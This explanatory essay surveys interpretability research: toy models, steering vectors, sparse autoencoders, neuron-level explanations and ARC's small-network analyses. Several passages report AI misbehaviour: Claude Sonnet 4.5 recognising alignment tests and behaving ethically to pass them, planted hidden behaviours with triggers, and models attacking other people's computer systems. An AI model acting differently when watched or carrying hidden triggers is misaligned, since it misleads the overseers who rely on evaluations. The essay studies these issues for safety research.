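Llama sometimes computed the correct sum but gave the wrong month. For example, when asked which month is twenty months after October, it can reach 30 internally and then fail to convert that to the correct month. When it answered a month question incorrectly, copying its internal activity into an addition problem revealed the correct total 63% of the time.

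The idea that networks represent numbers on circles held in Llama, but a prediction about which circle a model would use failed on the real task closest to the toy problem. Llama computes sums on circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and it uses the same 28 neurons (about 0.2% of their layer) for ordinary addition as for months, weekdays and hours. A network trained only on clock arithmetic doesn't need ordinary addition, but a language model needs it constantly and can reuse it for calendar and clock problems.

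Even the circles are weaker evidence than they look. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same repeating patterns in every language model it examined, including ones with quite different architectures, and also in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Round numbers are common in writing, which would be enough to produce a pattern that repeats every ten. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger pattern than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a simple classifier did well at identifying a number's last digit from the transformer's representations and could not do so from the LSTM's.

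Fu and colleagues conclude that a repeating pattern alone doesn't show that a model has learned modular structure, and they list Nanda's study among those that made this inference. That seems a little harsh, because Nanda's team had also tested the pattern by removing it, and Kantamneni and Tegmark had intervened on their models too. The warning applies better to anyone who finds a familiar pattern in a large model and assumes that it uses the same mechanism as the toy model.

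### From a maze to Claude

The toy result with the clearest practical use in a frontier model came from a network that moves a mouse through mazes towards cheese. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023) describes the network, which has 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

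The researchers recorded the network's internal activity in a maze with cheese and subtracted its activity in the same maze without cheese. They called the difference the cheese vector. If three units had values of 5, 2 and 1 with cheese and 1, 2 and 1 without, the vector would be (4, 0, 0). Subtracting it from activity of (6, 3, 0) in a new maze would leave (2, 3, 0). When the researchers subtracted the real vector, the mouse ignored the cheese. Alex Turner, a member of the team, then made a "top right vector" and added it to the network's activity, which drew the mouse to that corner. The two vectors also worked together, and neither required retraining.

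The same method works on language models. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, takes the difference in internal activity, and adds or subtracts it later as a steering vector. According to *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the maze work led to the discovery that this works in language models. The discovery might have happened anyway, since researchers had been doing arithmetic on the internal representations of words for about a decade.

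Two years later, Anthropic used steering in an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

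The misbehaviour rate with no awareness at all could be higher than 8%, because the vector only partly suppressed the model's awareness. It could also be lower, because changing a model's internal activity can make it misbehave for unrelated reasons. Google DeepMind regards telling such side effects apart from the effect of reduced awareness as a core difficulty of this work. A useful check is to subtract random vectors of the same size and measure how much misbehaviour they cause. Even with this uncertainty, the result showed that the 0% could not be relied on, which Anthropic needed to know before releasing the model.

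The method used on the maze network transferred. Anthropic needed no knowledge of how the mouse finds cheese, and made its best vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The mechanism in the maze network did not carry over even to a closely related toy network. The original team had found channels that carry information about where the cheese is. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extended the work to mazes with several targets and found no such specialised channels. That network marks regions of the maze with strongly negative activity, which becomes much more positive as the mouse collects what is there.

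This history supports toy research, though not quite for the reason its defenders usually give, which is that explaining a small system prepares researchers to explain a large one. Researchers developed the technique on a small system because they could try things quickly there, and it worked on a large system that they still understood poorly. Anthropic used it on a model's awareness of being tested, a problem the maze network could not have revealed because it has no such awareness.

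Some researchers have also moved the vectors themselves from small models to larger ones. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite an experiment in which a steering vector almost eliminated a hidden behaviour that researchers had planted in a model with half a billion parameters. The researchers then trained a small network to translate the vector for two other models, with 1.5 billion and three billion parameters, where it reduced the planted behaviour from nearly 100% of triggered cases to under 5%. This is a stronger kind of transfer than reusing a method, but the larger models were still small, and the behaviour had also been planted in them.

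### Two failures that came earlier

A toy finding can also fail before anyone tries it on a large model. In early 2025, researchers described a small network that seemed to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. One neuron can ordinarily do this for one input, so the simplest strategy is to get 50 inputs right and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower error than this strategy, so it looked like a clean example of computation in superposition.

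*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, published later that year, traced the advantage to an accident in the set-up. A route around the network's neurons was supposed to pass each input through unchanged, but it mixed in a little of the other inputs. The neurons could therefore lower the error by correcting the mixture, without computing the extra functions. In the re-analysis, reducing the mixing also reduced the network's advantage over the simple strategy. The network's mechanism is therefore no reason to expect computation in superposition in large models. The result doesn't affect the separate absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues.

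Critics can point out that researchers misunderstood a network they had built themselves, even though it was simple enough to write down in a few lines. Defenders can answer that other researchers found the mistake within months because they could easily vary the mixing and retrain the network. A similar mistake in a study of a large model would probably have been harder to find.

The other failure concerns simplifying a model after training it, which researchers often do to make it easier to study. Dan Friedman and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained transformers on artificial tasks, such as sequences of brackets in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one, then simplified them, for instance by keeping only the few directions in which a model's internal activity varies most. The simplified versions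 behaved much like the originals on data similar to the training data, but matched them less well on new kinds of input, such as more deeply nested brackets. Sometimes the simplified version failed on new inputs that the original could handle, and sometimes it did better than the original.

An explanation of a network is also a simplified version of it, so this result applies to the successes too. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix to numbers below 100 and tested it on sums of those numbers. They noticed that GPT-J's representations change sharply at 100, which suggests that it handles three-digit numbers differently. This hardly matters for addition. But someone explaining how a model decides whether to obey an instruction will mostly have ordinary instructions to test the explanation on, and the dangerous cases may be unlike any of them.

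### What nobody has counted

People discussing whether toy results transfer cite induction heads, trigonometric addition and steering vectors because these worked, at least in part. Nobody has counted the toy findings that failed in a larger model and went unpublished, or the presumably much larger number that no one has tested at scale.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of which findings to test could matter. Suppose researchers have published 200 toy findings and tested ten of them in large models, where six held. The success rate among those ten is 60%, but researchers probably chose them because they seemed likely to hold, so the rate across all 200 could be lower. It would be about 8% if 5% of the other 190 would hold and about 51% if half would, and the six known successes are equally compatible with both.

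Advocates can easily turn such a list into a general rule. Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, want a law requiring large AI companies to release small versions of their most powerful models for outsiders to study. They argue that safety methods developed on small models "reliably transfer" to much larger ones. Most of their direct evidence is a handful of successful experiments, and one of the four authors also led the experiment with the planted behaviour. They also cite the toy models of superposition as showing that features keep the same directions as models grow, but those toy models were not language models.

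Most of what outside researchers know first-hand about transfer concerns the step from tiny networks to medium-sized ones. Yin and Steinhardt studied models of up to seven billion parameters, Kantamneni and Tegmark up to eight billion, and Olsson and colleagues up to 13 billion. The results from inside Claude came from Anthropic, which owns the model.

Someone could get a fairer count by listing every toy finding published in a given year, drawing a random sample, testing each sampled finding in the largest open models available, and publishing the failures along with the successes. Many toy papers include no prediction about larger models, so the tester would first have to work out what would count as a failure.

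## What happened when the superposition idea was scaled up?

The superposition model of 2022 implied that if a real language model stores its features as overlapping directions in its internal activity, and only a few are active at a time, researchers should be able to search that activity and recover the features one by one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spent years on this search, in larger and larger models. By late 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped propose superposition, was arguing that the field had misread its evidence.

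### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for the search is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reads a model's internal activity and tries to rebuild it from a few features. It takes a list of numbers *x*, the activity at one token, and computes a much longer list *f*, which gives the strength of each feature. It then rebuilds *x* from *f*:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x*′ = *Df* + *c*

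*E*, *D*, *b* and *c* are parameters, and each column of *D* is one feature's direction, with a length of 1. Training reduces this loss:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x*′‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by *λ*, which grows with the total strength of the active features. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild *x* from many arbitrary mixtures, and nothing in the loss would favor the directions the model uses.

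The pentagon of five features in two dimensions, A to E, shows how the penalty helps and when it fails. Suppose the autoencoder has already learned the five correct directions and only A is active, with a strength of 1. It could rebuild the activity from A alone, for a penalty of *λ*, or from A's neighbours B and E at a strength of 1.62 each, for a penalty of 3.24*λ*. Training favours the smaller penalty, so the autoencoder correctly uses A. But if A and C are both active, their sum points exactly along B, with a length of 0.62. Rebuilding it from B alone gives a penalty of 0.62*λ*, compared with 2*λ* for A and C, so the autoencoder picks out B, which isn't active. Recovery, like storage in superposition, works best when features are rarely active together.

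The penalty can also favor a worse list of features. Every lion is an animal. If "lion" and "animal" have perpendicular directions, rebuilding the activity for a lion from both adds a penalty of 2*λ*, while using a single combined feature adds only 1.41*λ*. An autoencoder can therefore lower its loss by learning an "animal" feature that does not activate on lions. David Chanin and colleagues found gaps of this kind in language models in 2024. One feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", so anyone using it as a detector would miss cases for no visible reason.

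In late 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested the method on synthetic data whose true features they knew, and it recovered those features when the settings were right. That was a fair reason to try it on a language model, but nobody knows a language model's true features, so the results can't be checked against them.

### From 512 neurons to Claude

Anthropic had already tried to design language models with cleaner neurons, but some superposition seemed to survive in the neurons' weaker activity. It then trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in October 2023, argues that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. For example, one neuron in the small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

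The team's main autoencoder turned the activity of the 512 neurons into 4,096 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. A human rater scored neurons and features out of 14. The median feature got 12, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. When the researchers artificially switched on a feature, the model produced matching text.

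Anthropic announced that the main obstacle to interpreting large models was now engineering rather than science. This was a bold claim that findings from a very small model would transfer to large ones. The study had shown that people could understand the small model's features, but had not tested whether the features let anyone do something they couldn't do before.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. It also changed what the autoencoders decomposed, which mattered two years later. The earlier autoencoders had decomposed the activity of neurons, while these decomposed the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, at a point about halfway through the model.

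The three autoencoders had about one million, four million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the original activity. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the team had trained the autoencoders only on text. When the researchers held that feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. They also found features for flattery, deception and security flaws in code, but warned that a deception feature doesn't by itself show that a model deceives anyone.

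The method had scaled in the sense that it still produced features people could interpret, but about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active. Claude could name the boroughs of London, yet the team found features for only about 60% of them. OpenAI reported a similar shortfall that June, after training an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's internal activity. When its researchers replaced that activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

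The features were also in doubt. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams got different results when they mapped the same model. A feature that supposedly meant "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Researchers also trained autoencoders on transformers with random parameters, which have learned nothing, and found that they often could not distinguish these transformers from trained ones by the usual average scores.

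### The test on harmful intent

In 2024 Google DeepMind released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, using over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Its researchers had also improved the design. The original sparsity penalty makes every feature look weaker than it is, because slightly shrinking the feature activations *f* reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. The newer versions largely corrected this and reconstructed a model's activity more accurately with the same number of active features.

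In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues on that team reported the results of using the autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the detector's training data. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples a single direction in the model's activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe can rely on accidental patterns in its training examples. The team hoped that features learned without labels would correspond to harm itself, and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

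The autoencoders' features did worse than a linear probe. No single feature could separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also worked on new requests of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The linear probe was nearly perfect on both. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoders' reconstruction of the model's activity, instead of the original activity, also did significantly worse on unfamiliar requests. The autoencoders had evidently lost some of the information that the task needed.

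Other comparisons came out the same way. On AxBench, a benchmark from early 2025, sparse autoencoders were not competitive with simple methods at either detecting concepts or steering a model towards them. Smith and colleagues moved their main effort away from sparse autoencoders and guessed that the field had over-invested in them. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's team judged that it had learned little from six months of improving reconstruction scores but a lot from tests on practical tasks.

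A defender of the autoencoders could fairly object that harmful intent favors probes as a test case, because people know what it is and can label thousands of examples. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it should have the advantage where nobody knows what to label.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

The one-layer model had three features for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third puzzled the team until they worked out that it responded to base64 that decodes to ordinary text, a distinction nobody would have trained a probe to detect.

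A better-known case is Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to stand in for the model's neurons. The researchers asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before Claude began the second line, although they had set out to show that it picks its rhyme only at the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit".

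Although Smith and colleagues were disappointed with sparse autoencoders, they found them fairly helpful for noticing accidental patterns in their own datasets. When Anthropic compared the features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at different points in its later training, features for fake or suspicious content had strengthened most. This fits the model's awareness of being tested, which Anthropic's researchers suppressed with a steering vector. Drawing on such experience, a 2025 position paper by Kenny Peng and colleagues recommends using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones.

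The gaps in an autoencoder's list of features do less harm in this kind of work. If a feature is missing, the researcher misses one discovery, and if a feature is misleading, an experiment can expose it, as one could have done with "rabbit". In a monitor, a missing feature lets a harmful request through. Because the list has gaps, an autoencoder can't support the claim that first interested safety researchers, that a model contains no feature for deceiving its users.

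### Back to the neurons

While some researchers were losing faith in autoencoders, others tested whether autoencoders had been necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoder features with the neurons that sit between a transformer's attention heads. Researchers tracing a circuit try to account for a behaviour with as few units as possible, and the paper found that circuits made of neurons could be as small as those made of autoencoder features. Both lead authors had worked on AxBench.

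The broadest challenge came that October in Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, spends much of the essay revisiting his own evidence. The most famous mixed neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata noticed that both are V-shaped. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and round shapes suppress it. He also revisits a circuit he found with Chris Olah in 2019, in which a car detector seemed to spread into several dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car there for later use. He now reports that no later part of the network uses that combination, and that he knows of no other circuit like it.

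He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that engineers had since introduced for other reasons. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version, which had the same size and training data. He then varied the network's size over a 300-fold range. Smaller networks had neurons for coarser concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, and larger ones had neurons for particular cars. He found no size at which the network grouped unrelated things together.

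His figures for language models are rougher. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity, so a neuron with a different job on each side counts as two single-job poles. If the poles were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

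Whether a neuron does one job or several depends on what counts as one job. One of Cammarata's neurons started out as a detector for the letters "iy". Later in training it also responded to the abbreviation "diy", and then to the phrase "do it yourself", in which those two letters never occur side by side. Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and counts it as a single branching concept, but another reader could call it two concepts linked by the neuron's training history. A stronger example is a neuron in a frontier model that responded to "pr", some base64 web addresses and some Bengali text. These seemed unrelated until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr".

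Better tools explain part of the change since 2023, when an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using current AI tools on the same model, he finds that about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. But the standard also changed, and the blogger thezvi warned in *I Can See Everything* against comparing 1.7% directly with 90%. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely and called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

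A looser definition matters less if the resulting descriptions make correct predictions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion. Given an AI-written description of a neuron, a judge could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though comparison with random text is an easy test. AI agents could also use a description to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text. The team concedes that some neurons are genuinely mixed. Its members include Thomas McGrath, who had solved a small case of the toy model exactly in 2022.

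The descriptions work best for strong activity, and Tigges and colleagues argue that the rest hardly matters. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activity in the model's expert neurons (neurons divided into groups, only a few of which process any given token), the model's loss rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Each neuron may be easier to describe in a larger model, but an explanation of one token's prediction has about twenty times as many parts.

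Weak activity may also carry its own meaning. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, 2026) links different concepts to different ranges of a single neuron's activity. Intervening in only one range changed the target concept and damaged other concepts much less than switching off the whole neuron did.

### What the new findings contradict

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, distinguished what makes a neuron fire from what it contributes when it does. Earlier work had often conflated the two. Their work relies on the fact that a transformer neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. If that vector combined two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both every time it fired. Shone and Dunlap found such combinations in about 1% or fewer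 of the cases they sampled.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron's output adds "John" in both cases. Much of the earlier work relied on automated descriptions of when neurons fire, and such a description of this neuron doesn't mention John. The older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs can therefore be correct, but the new result undermines the conclusion that such neurons are useless for understanding a model.

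None of this refutes the toy model's central result. The five-feature network stores its features in a compressed list of numbers, and the closest counterpart in a transformer is the residual stream, not the neurons. Cammarata rejects superposition as a general principle of learning, but his main evidence concerns neurons. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes the neurons as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects the residual stream and attention to need their own tools. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet worked on the residual stream, so cleaner neurons don't show that those autoencoders were unnecessary.

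The absolute-value networks of 2022 are more open to doubt. They did have neurons, which responded to mixtures of features when features were very sparse, and large models apparently do this much less than researchers inferred. One plausible reason is that the features in the basic toy model were unrelated. A network that lacks room for all its unrelated features can only drop some or overlap them, but a real network can also merge related ones, as Cammarata's smaller networks did with kinds of car. Elhage and colleagues had seen a hint of this when correlated features sometimes collapsed into a single direction.

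Researchers nevertheless came to routinely apply conclusions about toy neurons to real ones. As late as January 2026, *NeuronScope* (2026) cited Elhage and colleagues for the claim that many neurons, in practice, respond to several unrelated patterns. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that autoencoders split some of that network's mixed neurons into clearer features. This doesn't settle whether the patterns are unrelated, because an autoencoder could split a V-shape detector into cat faces and car fronts even if the network treats them as the same thing. Researchers would also have to show that later layers use the two parts differently.

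On 3 December, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to decompose models completely, now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, though nothing in the update contradicts the toy model or the belief in mixed neurons. Other reasons are unrelated to features. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their outputs catches less, and Anthropic needs to investigate real misbehaviour, including attacks by its models on other people's computer systems.

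Lindsey and Cammarata have both moved away from the programme of 2023, but they disagree about whether to try to understand a whole network first. Cammarata thinks each explained neuron makes its neighbours easier to explain, so understanding the whole network may be easier than picking out "deception" alone. Anthropic has decided not to wait until it understands a whole network.

### Did the toy mislead the field?

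Cammarata thinks researchers stopped studying networks directly because the networks looked tangled. Superposition gave them a reason not to ask what cats and cars have in common, which he thinks they could have answered with a few seconds' thought. If neurons were readable all along, the field spent several years and a lot of computing power on a detour.

The toy model didn't start the detour away from neurons. In 2020, researchers were already struggling with neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and they proposed superposition as an explanation two years before anyone built the toy model. In 2023, a rater could not interpret the typical neuron in a real but tiny language model, and the AI agents that now write and test descriptions of neurons were not yet available. Someone who had never heard of the toy model would also have looked for a better unit than the neuron.

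If any small system misled people, it was more likely the one-layer language model. Cammarata finds that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. A model with only 512 neurons for everything people write about may therefore be one of the worst places to judge whether neurons are readable. This remains a guess because nobody has yet rated neurons from one-layer models and large ones by the same method, but it would be easy to test.

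The evidence against the measure of progress is stronger. An autoencoder that merges "lion" with "animal" scores better even though its list of features is worse. If a score is nearly the same for trained and random networks, it can't be evidence that a method reveals what training produced. Linear probes take very little compute, so researchers could have run something like DeepMind's comparison on small models in 2023.

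The neuron work is an unplanned test of whether a mistaken picture of features caused the autoencoders' failure. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as the autoencoders had. If the mistaken picture had been the cause, abandoning it should have helped more. Neurons did better at steering models, where they about matched trained methods, and at helping an auditor find hidden behaviours.

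A practical test can also mislead if it measures the wrong task. If researchers had judged autoencoders in 2023 only by how well they detected harmful intent, they might have dropped the method before anyone saw Claude plan a rhyme. The convenient measure used in the neuron studies could mislead in the same way, because a 2.9% rise in loss could be spread thinly over all text or concentrated in the rare situations that matter for safety. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes a related point by comparing Goodfire's results with the field's original aim of explaining and anticipating harmful behaviour in situations nobody had thought to try.

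A reconstruction score can still be useful for training a tool, as shown by Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate internal activity into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained them on such a score but judged them by whether AI agents could use them to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the autoencoders did better than agents without them. Anthropic now monitors its models in production using systems based on tools that put internal activity into words, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

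## Must tiny networks be understood before large ones?

Casper thought interpretability researchers were spending too much time on toy models. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works mostly on the theory of alignment, thinks they moved on from toy models too early. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC more or less understands one with 32 parameters, but did not manage to understand one with 432 despite substantial effort.

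ARC thinks that people who hope to understand networks completely have put too little work into "fully understanding slightly complex models" and too much into partly understanding enormous ones. Other groups also study tiny networks. Most months, Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* presents a small network, such as one that counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten, and asks entrants to work out the network's algorithm, but ARC wants more than a description of the algorithm.

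### An explanation that produces a number

ARC defines an explanation of why a network performs well as a *mechanistic estimate* of its performance, worked out from the network's parameters rather than its test results. If a network chooses among ten numbers, "10% accurate" is a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one. A better explanation gives a more accurate estimate.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but the working rule in its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. One of its examples is the share of whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them at random and finds that 520 do. Sampling then gives an estimate of about 52%. A mechanistic estimate starts from a reason to expect half, with no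 reason to think that one number's result bears on another's. The checks therefore settle only those 1,000 numbers, and the estimate stays within a few millionths of a percentage point of 50%. This is much closer to the truth, but only because the assumptions are good. If they were false, the estimate could be terrible.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate a network's accuracy, rather than just measure it, because it is interested in failures too rare to measure. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simpler case, in which something happens only if three independent conditions all hold. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, testers would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to see it happen. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate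 each probability separately and multiply them, using about three million inputs in total.

ARC judges a mechanistic estimate in two ways. The practical measure compares its squared error with that of random sampling when both use the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that, given suitable advice about a network's structure, some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling. The other measure, surprise accounting, sets a standard for full understanding and is easiest to follow with a small example.

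### Ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC discusses in detail reads two numbers and has to say which position holds the second-largest, which with two numbers is simply the smaller. It has two neurons and reads the numbers *x*₀ and *x*₁ one after the other:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*Ax*₀)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*Bh*₁ + *Ax*₁)

scores = *Ch*₂

Here *h* is the activity of the two neurons, *A* contains two parameters, and *B* and *C* contain four each. The position with the higher score is the network's answer. Using its analysis, ARC wrote a perfect version by hand, with *A* = (1, −1), *B* = (−1, 1; 1, −1) and *C* = (1, −1; −1, 1), where a semicolon separates the rows. After the second number, the two neurons hold ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₀) and ReLU(*x*₀ − *x*₁), and the scores are *x*₁ − *x*₀ and *x*₀ − *x*₁. If the inputs are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number and 2 and 0 after the second.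 The scores are 2 and −2, so the network's answer is the first position, which is correct.

The trained network follows this pattern only roughly. ARC first rescaled the neurons, which changes nothing about the network's behaviour. It then found that every parameter has the same sign as in the perfect version, and that the entries of *B* fall on the expected side of 1 in size. These facts are enough to prove that the second score minus the first always has the form

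*D* = *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁

with both coefficients positive. Their values depend on which neurons are active, and this divides the plane of possible inputs into six wedges that meet at the origin. *D* should be negative whenever *x*₁ is the larger number and positive whenever *x*₀ is.

In four of the wedges, it's enough for the correct coefficient to be the larger one. For instance, when both inputs are positive and *x*₁ is well above *x*₀, *D* is always negative if *a*₁ is greater than *a*₀. In the other two wedges, which contain the diagonal where *x*₀ = *x*₁, the coefficients have to be almost equal, or the network will get close pairs wrong. In the trained network, they agree to about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

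A mismatch of 1 part in 2,048 tilts the line at which the network changes its answer by about 1/4,096 of a radian from the diagonal. The network is wrong in the thin wedge between the two lines at each end, and the two wedges take up 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full turn of 2π. ARC draws the inputs from a bell curve that is the same in every direction, so the network should be wrong about once in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000 pairs. The measured error rate is very close to that. Someone who tested 13,000 random pairs instead would have a 37% chance of seeing no error.

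Surprise accounting measures, in bits, how much the explanation relies on coincidence. A check with two equally likely outcomes adds one bit, and a match to 1 part in 2¹¹ adds 11.

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each entry of *B* is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients nearly match in the two diagonal wedges | 22 |
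| Total | 40 |

The accuracy adds almost nothing to the total, because the calculation predicts it nearly exactly. ARC then compares the 40 bits with the amount of selection that training did when it picked these parameters from all the possible ones. If the 40 bits don't exceed that amount, training accounts for any coincidence the explanation leaves, and ARC calls this full understanding. ARC didn't calculate the amount of selection, but judged that 40 bits plausibly matches it, since training probably had to push the two diagonal coefficients together. The parameters' storage size sets only a loose upper limit on the amount of selection, because ten ordinary 32-bit numbers occupy 320 bits.

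### From 32 parameters to 432

ARC describes this analysis as fairly brute-force, because it checks the wedges one by one. The number of such regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the same approach would soon need far more bits than the parameters contain. It was already impractical for a network with four neurons and 32 parameters, which finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. For that network, ARC used approximate symmetries between its parts to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, though it is less sure than with the first network. It could also build an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

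The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers, and finds the second-largest with 95.3% accuracy. Part of its computation is easy to follow. Neurons 2 and 4 together track the largest number so far, starting from zero. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the pair's previous values, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't.

| New number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
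|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Three more neurons build on this pair. Two of them track what the largest number would be if one particular position were left out, which is useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum. ARC extended this idea to all ten positions in a hand-built network that reaches 99% accuracy.

But even if ARC's design does the task well, the trained network may do it differently. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its design. Most of the other 11 are densely connected. The descriptions of the readable neurons are only approximate, and their errors grow as the neurons become more complex. ARC has no estimate of the network's accuracy that can compete with sampling, so by its own standard it doesn't have an adequate explanation.

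That standard is demanding partly because sampling works so well on a network this small. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a thousand runs take about three million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Those runs typically give the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic method would have to come at least as close with no more arithmetic. It would also have to do so on average over many versions of the network with noise added to the parameters, since a single estimate can be close by luck. ARC posted this as a public challenge and said that for most of its larger models it would consider success a major research breakthrough.

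Two readers made progress in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found that the activity of four neurons mostly depends on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. A formula using these three quantities accounted for 99% of the variation, though only about 95% on some subsets of inputs. The reader had not yet looked at ten of the other neurons. The other reader found that disabling almost any neuron badly damages the network's accuracy. In this second reader's account, the network encodes positions as an angle that turns as it reads the sequence, then makes a smaller correction that depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

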